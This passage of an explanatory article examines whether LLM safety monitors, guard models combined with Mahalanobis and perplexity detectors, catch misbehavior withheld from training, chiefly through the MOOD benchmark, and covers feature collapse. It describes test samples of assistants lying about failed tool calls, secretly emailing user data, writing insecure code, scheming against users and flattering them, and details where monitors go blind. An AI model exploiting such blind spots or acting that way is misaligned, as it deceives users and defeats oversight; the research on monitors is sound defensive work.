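# Can narrowly trained safety monitors stay sensitive to misbehavior they were never shown?

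## Safety monitors, distance-based detectors and how a monitor can go blind

A safety monitor is a program that runs alongside an AI system and flags anything that looks harmful. For a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), the monitor reads the user's messages, the assistant's replies and, in some products, the commands the assistant sends to other software. It then outputs a score, and a high score may block the reply or send the conversation to a person for review. Developers rely on monitors partly because the underlying model is hard to fix. Despite years of research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, the most promising defenses today are monitors, according to *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026).

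The usual monitor is a guard model, a language model that developers fine-tune (train further) to label a conversation safe or unsafe, such as Meta's Llama Guard or OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. In the simplest design, a small added layer converts the model's internal state into a probability that the conversation is unsafe. Other guard models write out some reasoning before giving a verdict.

The labels come from failures people already know about, and no list of those is complete. A defense against one jailbreak often fails against the next. In the university lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) makes the general point that a model's training set is fixed, while the world keeps changing and there is no limit to the number of classes the model has never seen.

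More data of the same kind does not help either. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, give the example of a chatbot that answers weather questions. Users can type anything, but the training examples all concern weather. Even infinitely many weather questions would not determine how the chatbot responds to a tax question. Valdenegro-Toro advises against collecting strange inputs and training a classifier to recognize them in most settings, because such a classifier does well on the kinds of strangeness in its sample but is likely to fail on others.

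### Two questions about a conversation

Some monitors, called guard models, judge whether an input is unsafe. Others, called out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, score how much an input differs from the training data, whether or not it is harmful.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference with function calls, the commands an assistant sends to other programs. Suppose every function call in the training data succeeds, and every conversation containing one is labeled "safe". After release, a call fails and the assistant tells the user that it worked. The guard model has learned to treat function calls as safe, so it misses the lie. But the error message is unlike anything in the training data, so an OOD detector can flag it without any information about lying.

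A good OOD detector will also flag harmless conversations that differ from the monitor's training data, such as a polite conversation in Swahili when the training data were in English. This is why Feng and colleagues run the detector alongside a guard model. They add that developers can check the flagged conversations and add the harmless ones to the training data, after which they no longer count as novel. A harmful conversation that resembles the training data is a worse problem, because it may raise no alarm for anyone to check. Whether the detector misses it depends on what the detector measures.

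### Features and distances

Most of the detectors discussed here measure distance inside a neural network. A network processes an input x in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations. The activations at a chosen layer, usually the last one before the output, are called the features or representation of the input, written f(x). If f(x) contains m numbers, it places the input at a point in m-dimensional space. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) used an image network with 512 features.

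Raw inputs can be far apart even when their content is the same. For example, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change almost every pixel value while leaving the picture the same to a viewer. Distances between features can follow content better if the network has learned suitable features.

The simplest measure is Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line kind:

‖a − b‖ = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a_m − b_m)²)

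Sun and colleagues turn it into a detector as follows. They rescale every feature vector to length 1, giving z = f(x)/‖f(x)‖, and store these vectors for the whole training set. For a new input they compute the distance to every stored vector, sort the results, and take the k-th smallest as the score:

r_k(x) = ‖z − z₍k₎‖

With 50,000 training images they used k = 50. A large r_k means that the new input has few neighbors among the training data.

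Mahalanobis distance works from a summary of the training features and needs no stored copies. The summary has two parts. One is the center μ, the average feature vector. The other is the covariance matrix Σ, a table that records how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair of features varies together. The distance is then

d_M(x) = √((f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ))

where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the matrix. Its effect is to divide each deviation from the center by the typical spread in that direction, so that a step in a direction where the training data hardly vary counts for a lot.

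Take a network with only two features. Say that one tracks the length of a reply and the other tracks how many technical terms it contains, and that in training long replies tend to be technical. After scaling, let the center be μ = (0, 0), let each feature have variance 1, and let their covariance be 0.8. For a point (a, b) the formula reduces to

d_M² = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36

where 0.36 is 1 − 0.8², the determinant of Σ. Now compare two replies:

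- Reply A, at (1, 1), is long and technical. Here d_M² = (1 − 1.6 + 1)/0.36 ≈ 1.11, so d_M ≈ 1.05.
- Reply B, at (1, −1), is long but has few technical terms. Here d_M² = (1 + 1.6 + 1)/0.36 = 10, so d_M ≈ 3.16.

Both replies are the same Euclidean distance from the center, √2 ≈ 1.41. Each of reply B's feature values is ordinary on its own, but the combination is rare, so reply B's Mahalanobis distance is three times reply A's.

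*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) applied this measure to the features of image classifiers. The method computes a separate center for each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, then scores an input by its distance to the nearest center. Feng and colleagues use a single center, fitted to the safe conversations in their training set. Both versions assume that the training features form one or more ellipsoidal clouds. Sun and colleagues rejected that assumption after a statistical test on their own network's features, which was one of their reasons for using neighbors.

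### Thresholds and error rates

A detector's scores become decisions when someone picks a threshold and flags everything above it. The metrics in this field differ mainly in which threshold they use. Suppose a detector gives whole-number scores from 1 to 6, and a tester runs it on 100 familiar, safe conversations and 20 that show a new kind of misbehavior.

| Score | Familiar and safe (100) | Novel and harmful (20) |
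|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 1 |
| 2 | 30 | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 |

**Recall at 1% false positives** is the share of bad cases caught when the threshold is set to flag 1% of safe ones. Flagging scores of 5 and above flags one safe conversation in 100 and catches 4 + 6 = 10 of the 20 harmful ones, so recall is 50%. Feng and colleagues use this metric for their main results. The false-positive rate is set low because monitors may screen a lot of traffic. Even at 1%, a service with a million ordinary conversations a day would have 10,000 false alarms daily.

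**FPR@95** is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of novel ones, so lower is better. Catching 19 of the 20 novel inputs means flagging every score of 2 or higher, which also flags 55 of the 100 safe conversations, so the FPR@95 is 55%.

**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on any single threshold. It is the chance that a random novel input scores higher than a random familiar one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Over the 2,000 possible pairs in the table, the AUROC is 0.89.

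This detector has an AUROC of 0.89, but it misses half of the harmful conversations at the threshold a developer could realistically use. Real detectors can also do well on average and fail on individual cases. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits and used its uncertainty to detect pictures of clothing. The AUROC was 0.97, but the network was still highly confident about some of the clothing pictures.

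FPR@95 is also easy to misread because researchers define it in two opposite ways. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark for image detectors, counts novel inputs as the positives, which gives the definition above. The benchmark's first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), and Sun and colleagues count familiar inputs as the positives. Under their definition, the threshold lets 95% of familiar inputs pass, and the metric is the share of novel inputs that also pass. In the table, that means flagging scores of 4 and above, which misses 6 of the 20 harmful conversations. The same detector then has an FPR@95 of 30% instead of 55%. AUROC is the same under both definitions.

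Neither detector was better on every test. Sun and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and tested both detectors on five other image collections. At a threshold that let 95% of familiar images pass, the nearest-neighbor detector missed 29% of novel images on average and the Mahalanobis detector missed 38%. The Mahalanobis detector did better on three of the five collections, including photographs of house numbers, where it missed 9% and the nearest-neighbor detector missed 28%. Its average was worse because of the other two collections, both made up of photographs of scenes. It missed 68% on one and 84% on the other, while the nearest-neighbor detector missed 18.5% and 48%.

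### Feature collapse and the bi-Lipschitz condition

Both distances depend on the network giving different features to different inputs. Feature collapse is the failure of that condition: the network maps different inputs to nearly the same features, so that no distance between features can tell them apart. In the extreme case the two inputs share a single point. Take a network that receives two numbers and keeps only the first:

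```
   input space                    feature space

   x  = (1, 0)    ─────┐
                       ├─────►    f(x) = f(x′) = 1
   x′ = (1, 100)  ─────┘
```

The inputs are 100 units apart, but their features are identical. If x is in the training data, x′ looks exactly as familiar. Any score computed from f alone must give x and x′ the same value, so changing the threshold or k cannot help. Mahalanobis distance can magnify a tiny difference by dividing it by a tiny spread, but it cannot separate x from x′ because the difference between their features is zero.

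van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, show a trained network doing nearly this. Their training data form two clusters in a plane, and they mark one point well away from both with a star. Training without constraints squeezes the whole plane onto a line, and the star lands on top of one of the clusters. The network has no incentive to do otherwise, because image classifiers trained on one domain lose features their labels do not need. Feng and colleagues suspect that the same thing happens inside guard models, and that it explains why many of their novel conversations look familiar in the features.

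One way to prevent collapse is to limit how far the network may distort distances. Let d(x, x′) be a distance between inputs. A network is bi-Lipschitz if there are two fixed positive numbers L₁ and L₂ such that, for every pair of inputs,

L₁·d(x, x′) ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂·d(x, x′)

The left side keeps the features sensitive to differences between inputs, which a detector needs to catch novel inputs. If L₁ = 0.1, two inputs that are 100 apart must have features at least 10 apart, so the network cannot map them to the same point. The network in the diagram fails this condition for every positive L₁. The right side keeps the features smooth, which a detector needs to avoid false alarms on slight variations of old inputs. If L₂ = 2, two inputs that are 0.5 apart can have features at most 1 apart, which stops a trivial change to a familiar input from moving its features far from the training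 data.

The choice of d determines which differences the lower bound preserves. Liu and colleagues want d to reflect meaning, such as how similar two sentences are in meaning. If d is plain pixel distance, the lower bound makes the network preserve sensor noise too. Because the condition concerns only distance, it can keep a novel input away from familiar ones, but the guard model still has to determine whether that input is harmful.

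### In-domain and out-of-domain novelty

A new input can be in-domain novelty, meaning a new class within the familiar kind of data, or out-of-domain novelty, meaning a different kind of data. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained to tell residential areas from industrial ones in satellite images. For that classifier, satellite images of forests and rivers are in-domain novelty, while handwritten digits and chest X-rays are out-of-domain novelty. To test the in-domain kind, Yang and colleagues hold back a third of a dataset's classes during training and use them as the novel inputs.

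Many image benchmarks instead divide OOD inputs into near and far, according to how much the novel images resemble the familiar ones. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues count photographs of other objects as near, and digits, textures and scenes as far. The two divisions do not match. Yang and colleagues point out that the standard near and far sets are both out-of-domain for a classifier trained only on X-rays, so a benchmark could cover both and never include an unfamiliar disease.

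A collapsed network can struggle to detect out-of-domain novelty, even when the difference is obvious to a person, as between a handwritten digit and a satellite image. Every training image was a satellite image, so the features that distinguish satellite images from other images never helped to separate residential from industrial areas, and training did nothing to preserve them. Detecting in-domain novelty requires different features, ones fine enough to separate a forest from the land uses the classifier was trained on. A detector can therefore be good at detecting one kind of novelty and poor at detecting the other.

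The same division applies to conversations, though less sharply. For a monitor trained on ordinary chat, a new style of manipulation in reply to an everyday question is in-domain novelty, while a long transcript of function calls and error messages is closer to out-of-domain novelty.

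## Guard models tested on seven kinds of misbehavior withheld from training

To test a guard model on misbehavior absent from its training data, you have to know what that data contained, and outsiders usually can't find this out for published models. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten published guard models on 1,445 prompts. The most accurate overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, scored 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks but 33.8% on 145 prompts written for the study. The model may generalize poorly to new attacks, or its developers may have trained it on the public prompts, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

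Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by training their own guard models. Their May 2026 benchmark, MOOD ("Misalignment Out Of Distribution"), has a training set of 85,164 conversations labeled safe or unsafe, and seven test sets of failures deliberately left out of training. The training prompts draw on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset for making assistants helpful and harmless. In a typical failure included in training, a user asks in which countries people are less intelligent, and the assistant provides a list. According to the documentation for the benchmark's code, *MOOD Bench*, the familiar conversations used for calibration also include function calls, so a function call alone does not make a conversation unfamiliar.

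The seven withheld types are:

- Jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request, for example by writing it in a simple cipher.
- Function-calling deception with missing tools. The assistant tries to create a playlist, gets an error message, and tells the user that the playlist is ready.
- Function-calling deception with hidden calls. A user asks whether 17 is a prime number, and the assistant emails out the user's profile and conversation log before answering.
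- Insecure code. The assistant completes a car-maintenance app with a database query that an attacker could hijack.
- Scheming. The assistant writes out a secret plan to harm the user and then gives friendly advice that follows the plan, such as telling an angry driver to take a walk on the shoulder of the road.
- Extreme sycophancy. The assistant praises a user's brilliance for asking whether to skip a check on some spark plugs.
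- Controlling behavior, in which the assistant nudges users toward acts that will damage them.

### Checking that the withheld failures are really absent

Feng and colleagues wrote a description of each type and used a language model to judge which conversations matched it. The descriptions matched between 92.8% and 100% of the conversations in each test set, but in the guard models' training data they matched at most 2.9% for six of the types and 7.8% for controlling behavior. The researchers attribute the matches in the training data mostly to mistakes by the judge.

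That may be right, but 7.8% of the training set would be more than 6,600 conversations, and the guard models catch controlling behavior more often than any other withheld type. High recall on controlling behavior is weaker evidence of generalization than high recall on the other types.

The test conversations overlapped heavily with the training data in length and reading level, so a monitor can't detect the new failures from those features alone.

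The labels have some noise in the other direction. In one jailbreak example, the user asks in an encoded message how to sabotage an airliner's navigation system, but the reply only describes how such systems work. A monitor that doesn't flag this conversation gets a lower recall score, although the reply seems harmless.

### Adding an OOD score to a guard score

For the Mahalanobis detector, Feng and colleagues use the guard model's features from the last hidden layer at the last token (a word or piece of a word).

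Their second detector uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gave a token a probability of 1/4 before seeing it, that token has a perplexity of 4. They fine-tune a language model on safe conversations only and average its perplexity over all the tokens of a new conversation. A high average means the conversation is unlike the safe ones.

The guard score and the OOD score have different scales. Mahalanobis distances here typically run from 50 to 100, while the guard model's raw outputs are much smaller. The combined score is a weighted sum:

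S_combined(x) = S_guard(x) + λ·S_OOD(x)

The authors set λ to the largest value that does not reduce recall on *known* failures at 1% false positives. They don't use the withheld failures to choose it, since a developer would not have them.

Suppose λ = 0.1 and a typical safe conversation has a guard score of −5 and a distance of 60, for a total of −5 + 0.1 × 60 = 1. Suppose also that the monitor flags any conversation with a total above 3, including 1% of safe ones. If a lie about a failed function call also had a guard score of −5 but a distance of 85, its total would be 3.5 and the monitor would flag it.

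The rule also limits how much a detector can contribute. If a detector scores ordinary safe conversations higher than known unsafe ones, a large λ will reduce recall on known failures, so the detector gets a small weight. It may then add little to the combined score even if it recognizes novelty well.

### Recall on known and withheld failures

The main results are for guard models built on Gemma 2 9B, a 9-billion-parameter Google model from 2024. All figures in the table are recall at a 1% false positive rate.

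| Failure type | Guard alone | Five guards | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known failures | 90.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden calls | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
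| Scheming | 37.1% | 28.8% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Sycophancy | 49.9% | 48.2% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 80.4% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 37.1% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven withheld types | 31.3% | 29.5% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The last row is a recalculation, because the published averages match the table only if known failures count as an eighth test set. Including them overstates how well every monitor catches new failures. On the seven withheld types alone, the guard model catches 31.3%, and adding both detectors raises this to 39.2%. OOD detection therefore adds about 8 points, compared with the 7 points in the published figures, but from a lower starting rate.

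The averages also combine very different results. The guard model catches most controlling behavior and about half of the sycophancy, but almost none of the function-calling deception or insecure code. The OOD detectors barely change that. The best result of any method on those three types was 14.7%, on hidden calls. It came from a different monitor, a language model instructed to rate how well each conversation follows a written set of principles. This judge did much worse overall, averaging 13.6% on the withheld types. It occasionally gave very poor ratings to ordinary safe conversations, so the threshold had to be extreme to keep false positives at 1%.

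Perplexity is weak partly because it averages surprise over all tokens. Flattery runs through a sycophantic reply and makes many tokens surprising, whereas a function-calling lie is routine except for a few false words at the end. In a conversation of 300 tokens, each with a surprise (the logarithm of its perplexity) of 1, raising five tokens to 8 lifts the average only to about 1.12, while raising 100 to 3 lifts it to 1.67. Adding perplexity to the Mahalanobis monitor accordingly improved recall on sycophancy but cut recall on hidden calls from 8.5% to 2.2%.

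It is less clear that adding both detectors to the guard model beats adding Mahalanobis distance alone, because the published figures differ slightly. At a 1% false-positive rate, the paper's main table gives average recall of 44.8% for the guard plus Mahalanobis and 45.7% for the guard plus both detectors, while an appendix table gives 43.1% and 44.8%. The authors' online *MOOD Bench Leaderboard* ranks the guard plus Mahalanobis first, with 46.7% against 46.5% for the guard plus both detectors. Most of the difference between the leaderboard and the paper comes from one test set, missing tools, where the leaderboard lists 17.4% recall and the paper lists 2.7%.

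The choice of threshold matters more. In the appendix, adding the Mahalanobis detector raises the published average from 44.1% to 56.3% at 2% false positives, but only from 33.7% to 34.9% at 0.5%. A developer who can tolerate very few false alarms would gain little from the detector.

### Why five guard models were no better than one

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task. Researchers hope that the members will agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Feng and colleagues trained five guard models and used the highest of their five scores, so that one high score could trigger an alarm. Average recall on the withheld types fell from 31.3% to 29.5% with Gemma 2 9B and rose from 24.0% to 25.8% with Qwen2.5 7B, a model from Alibaba. Feng and colleagues found that the members' outputs were highly correlated, so the ensemble behaved much like one model.

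This is unsurprising because all five guard models share the same pretrained weights. They were trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves those weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

Work on reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during its training, had already found this problem. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each into five reward models. Reward models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same replies. Ensembles drawn from different pretraining runs generalized better, but they still failed when every member made the same mistake.

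Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found a similar pattern in 278 small models that answered geometry questions about cities. The models differed only in their pretraining seeds and had nearly the same pretraining loss. After fine-tuning on a new task, their accuracy on a type of question missing from the fine-tuning data ranged from 7% to 50%. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually made much less difference.

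A third result puts numbers on the lost disagreement. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained small text models that shared the first part of their training and then continued separately. Let b/T be the shared fraction of training, and R the disagreement that remains, as a fraction of the disagreement between fully independent models. They found that

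1 − R ≈ 0.857·(b/T)^0.445

Models that share half their training lose about 63% of their disagreement. With 62.5% shared, the formula gives a loss of about 70%, and training the rest with LoRA instead of updating all the weights reduced the disagreement by a further factor of two to four, leaving roughly 8% to 15% of the original. These models predicted text rather than judging safety, so the exact figures may not carry over to guard models. But a guard model shares almost all of its training with the other members of its ensemble, so its loss of disagreement is likely to be at least as large.

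An ensemble of independently pretrained guard models might do better. Feng and colleagues didn't test one, and few developers could afford to pretrain five language models for a monitor.

### Larger models and more varied training data

Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with three sizes of each model family. The table gives the average recall on the seven withheld types, recalculated as before.

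| Pretrained model | Guard alone | Guard + perplexity + Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.5% | 29.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.0% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 28.5% | 37.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.4% | 27.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.3% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 32.9% | 33.3% |

In the Qwen family, the smallest guard model with both detectors does slightly better than a guard model about 20 times its size without them. Results are less consistent in the Gemma family, where the two detectors together add less than half a point at 27 billion parameters. The authors suspect they trained the largest Gemma model poorly, since they used the same training settings for every size.

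They expect the upward trend to continue in larger production systems, which seems reasonable for jailbreaks and sycophancy. But the hardest types showed no upward trend. The guard model alone caught 0.0% of the insecure code at all six sizes, and never more than 0.9% of the deception with missing tools.

Production guard models also train on many more kinds of failure than MOOD includes. To test whether variety alone would solve the problem, Feng and colleagues added some of the withheld test sets to the training data and measured recall on the others. Some test sets resemble each other, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. For example, training on one kind of function-calling deception helps a model detect the other.

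So the authors compared two arrangements. In the "union" arrangement, they trained a separate guard model on each of the other six failure types and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six models flagged it. In the "all-but-one" arrangement, they trained a single guard model on all six types. Both can benefit if the test set resembles their training data, but only the single model learns from the varied data as a whole. If variety has a benefit of its own, the single model should perform better.

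| Failure type (Gemma 2 9B) | Original guard | Union of six guards | One guard, all other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

Variety clearly helped with scheming for all six pretrained models. It also helped with hidden calls here, but not with Qwen2.5 32B, where the union caught 3.9% and the single model 0.5%. Feng and colleagues conclude that varied data helps with some failures and that developers shouldn't rely on it alone.

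The comparison somewhat disadvantages the single model trained on varied data, because each of the six models in the union has its own 1% allowance for false alarms. Together they could flag up to 6% of safe conversations, while the single model may flag only 1%. The single model's average recall in this table is 52%, well above the 39% that the OOD detectors achieved without any extra data. For a developer who already has examples of related failures, adding them to the training set looks like the better first step. However, this barely helped with insecure code, which none of the other six types closely resembles.

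### The "safe-unsafe axis"

To understand when the Mahalanobis detector helps, Feng and colleagues plotted the features of the Qwen2.5 32B guard model using principal component analysis (PCA), which reduces thousands of dimensions to the few along which the data vary most. Familiar conversations fell mostly along one line, which the authors call the safe-unsafe axis. Sycophantic and controlling conversations also lay near this line, but function-calling deception and insecure code lay far from it.

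The Mahalanobis detector raised recall by 22.2 percentage points for jailbreaks and 6.5 for sycophancy, but by only 3.2 for insecure code, 3.0 for missing tools and 0.4 for hidden calls. Even with the detector, the monitor missed more than 96% of the conversations in each of the last three test sets, which looked the most unusual in the plot. The authors report that the detector helped most on the test sets farthest from the line. That is true of relative gains, but any rise from 0% is an infinite relative gain, and in percentage points the order is nearly reversed.

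The simplest explanation for why some test sets look familiar in the plot is that they aren't very novel. Feng and colleagues suspect feature collapse instead, but they did not test for it, and MOOD contains no measurement of it comparable to those for image classifiers.

The plot can't settle the matter, because PCA plots leave out the directions with little variation, and Mahalanobis distance gives those directions extra weight. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) used the 512 features of an image classifier trained on ten kinds of object to detect photographs of house numbers. The AUROC was 0.881 with only the nine directions of greatest variation and 0.941 with only the other 503, as good as with all 512. On the classifier's own task, those 503 directions gave only 20.5% accuracy, against 94.1% for the first nine. So a network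 can keep information it doesn't need to predict its labels in directions that a PCA plot leaves out, and a guard model might do the same.

### Guard features against pretrained features

One of the MOOD experiments seems to be evidence against collapse. If fine-tuning a guard model destroys useful distinctions, the original pretrained model's features should make a better OOD detector. Feng and colleagues tried both, and the guard model's features did better. With features from the last token, the published average was 44.8% for the guard model and 39.4% for the pretrained model. On the withheld types alone, the guard model's features scored 38.1% and the pretrained model's scored 32.1%, barely above the 31.3% achieved without an OOD detector.

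The choice of which tokens to take features from mattered just as much. When Feng and colleagues averaged the guard model's features over all tokens, recall on the withheld types was 31.9%, about the same as with pretrained features. They point out that the guard model makes its decision from the last token, so training concentrates information about safety there, and that only the last token can draw on the entire conversation. The second reason also holds for the pretrained model, so it can't explain the difference between the two.

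Fine-tuning made the last-token features more useful for this monitor, which gives developers a reason not to assume that a pretrained model is always the better basis for a detector. The guard model may still have lost some distinctions that the pretrained model had. Fine-tuning could have sharpened some features related to harm and merged others, with a net gain on these seven test sets.

The rule for combining scores may also have favored the guard model's features. The authors fitted the detector only to safe conversations, and the guard model has learned to separate unsafe conversations from safe ones. Known failures should therefore get large distances, which allows a large λ. In the pretrained model, known failures may lie among the safe conversations. The rule would then give the detector a small weight, however well it detects novelty. The authors compare two complete monitors and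 do not report how well each detector does by itself.

A researcher could test for collapse more directly by using labels that a real developer wouldn't have. They would train a simple classifier to separate honest function calls from deceptive ones, once on the guard model's features and once on the pretrained model's. If the classifier succeeded only on the pretrained features, fine-tuning would have removed the distinction. If it succeeded on both, the guard model's features would still contain the distinction, and Mahalanobis distance would have missed it. If it failed on both, the pretrained model's last-layer features would already have been inadequate, at least for a simple classifier. Each result would call for a different remedy, and the low recall in the MOOD table is compatible with all three.

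### False alarms on harmless Swahili

Feng and colleagues also measured how often OOD detection flags unfamiliar but harmless conversations. They translated safe conversations into Swahili and ran the Gemma 2 9B monitors on them, with thresholds still set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Monitor | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Guard alone | 0.0% |
| Guard + perplexity | 10.9% |
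| Guard + Mahalanobis | 98.4% |
| Guard + perplexity + Mahalanobis | 97.8% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis, with 20 Swahili examples | 7.6% |

Without the extra examples, the Mahalanobis monitor is unusable for Swahili speakers. The same figure is also evidence about feature collapse. Judging the safety of English conversations hardly requires a guard model to distinguish languages, yet its features still separate Swahili from the familiar conversations almost perfectly, so fine-tuning did not remove every distinction unnecessary for predicting the labels. The guard model could still lose subtler differences, such as a false sentence after an error message.

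Adding only 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data for the Mahalanobis detector reduced false alarms to 7.6%, while average recall on the misbehavior test sets stayed at 44.8%.

It may seem odd that 20 examples could matter among tens of thousands, but a few extreme points can enormously increase the spread by which Mahalanobis distance divides each deviation. If a fraction p of the training points form a group far out in one direction, the distance of that group's center from the overall center, measured in that direction, can be at most

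√((1 − p)/p)

If 20 of 40,000 safe conversations are in Swahili, then p = 0.0005 and the limit is about 45, however far out they lie. If the distance in that direction was 300 before, and all the other directions together contribute 60, the total falls from √(300² + 60²) ≈ 306 to at most √(45² + 60²) = 75, which is within the normal range for the MOOD detectors.

The same calculation points to a drawback, because the larger spread applies to every conversation that differs in the "Swahili direction", including harmful ones. Before the repair, a harmful Swahili conversation would probably have raised an alarm because of its language. Afterward, the monitor depends much more on the guard model to recognize the harm. The unchanged 44.8% doesn't measure this effect, since none of the seven misbehavior test sets is in Swahili.

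Other guard models give some reason for concern because their accuracy varies by language. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared two guard models' judgments with human labels on replies to 50 harmful prompts in each of several languages. The models agreed with the human labels 100% and 88% of the time in Korean, but 70% and 64% in Swahili. *AfriGuard* (2026) fine-tuned small guard models on English and African-language data together, and they still performed better in English.

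Feng and colleagues say the Swahili result supports their view that developers can easily remove such false alarms. But they tested only one language, using 20 examples of the same kind as the test conversations. Swahili is also an easy case because a reviewer can see at once what the flagged conversations have in common. A real service would receive many kinds of unfamiliar but harmless conversations at once, involving other languages, unfamiliar professions and new software tools, and some kinds would be too rare to supply 20 examples quickly. It is an open question whether Swahili examples would also reduce false alarms in another language, such as Yoruba. Even after the repair, the monitor flags more than 7% of harmless Swahili conversations, while its threshold allows for 1% of familiar ones.

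## Image classifiers trained on one domain lose features their labels do not need

The MOOD results do not show whether fine-tuning removes distinctions from a guard model. Researchers have measured that kind of loss in image classifiers, most clearly in networks trained on a single domain, such as satellite photographs or microscope images of colon tissue. Features that all the training images share cannot help such a network tell one class from another, as with the classifier of residential and industrial areas.

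### Why a linear classifier drops every direction but one

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, illustrate the loss with a model small enough to solve by hand. Each input has the form

x = y·a + s

where the label y is +1 or −1, a is a fixed direction that separates the two classes, and s is everything else about the input. The label is independent of s. The network computes features z = Ax and then a score w·z, whose sign gives the predicted class. Training minimizes

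average of log(1 + e^(−y·w·z)) + (λ/2)(‖w‖² + ‖A‖²)

The first term is large when the network is wrong or unsure. The second is weight decay, which penalizes large weights and is part of most training recipes.

Let a = (1, 0), and let s affect only the second number in x, so x = (y, s₂). In training, s₂ is −0.5 or +0.5 with equal probability, whatever the label. Suppose the network has a single feature, z = p·x₁ + q·x₂, so A is the pair of weights (p, q). The table compares a network that ignores the second number with one that uses it. Both have w = 2, and λ is 0.018.

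| | A = (2, 0) | A = (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| y·w·z on the training inputs | 4 | 3 or 5 |
| Classification loss | 0.018 | 0.028 |
| Weight decay | 0.072 | 0.081 |
| Total | 0.090 | 0.109 |

The extra weight q makes the score vary, which raises the average loss. Because the loss curve bends upward, a score that alternates between 3 and 5 has a higher average loss than a steady 4. The extra weight also increases the weight decay penalty. For this λ, the network in the first column is optimal, and the only other optimal network is the equivalent one with both signs flipped.

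For the input x′ = (1, 100), that network computes the feature 2·1 + 0·100 = 2, the same as for the training input (1, 0.5). The two inputs are therefore identical in feature space, even though x′ is more than 99 units from every training input. This is the collapsed network from the earlier diagram, and the calculation shows why ordinary training would produce it.

Weight decay matters most when s₂ never varies in training. If s₂ is always 0, q has no effect on the classification loss, and only weight decay shrinks it. In plain gradient descent, each step multiplies q by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. Yang and colleagues started training their main image network with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005. At those values, plain gradient descent would take about 14,000 steps to halve q. Momentum, which they also used, speeds up the decay, and lowering the learning rate slows it. A real network may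 therefore finish training with some of q left.

The derivation also requires that s be unrelated to any noise along a, which the paper does not state. Suppose the first number is y + n and the second is n, where n is random noise. The second number alone contains no information about the label, but subtracting it from the first recovers y exactly, so the best classifier uses both. Brightness could be such a feature in photographs. It may not differ between classes, but a network that classifies by color has to correct for it. Real networks can keep many features for this reason.

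### The information-bottleneck theorem

Yang and colleagues (2025) use two quantities from information theory to prove a result that holds whether or not the network is linear. The entropy H(z) is the average number of bits needed to record z. The mutual information I(u; v) is the number of bits of information u provides about v, and it is zero when the two are independent.

The theorem makes five assumptions:

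- The input consists of two independent parts, the domain features x_d and the class features x_y.
- In the training data, x_y alone determines the label y.
- The same input always produces the same features z.
- The features are sufficient, meaning that once z is known, the rest of the input adds nothing about the label.
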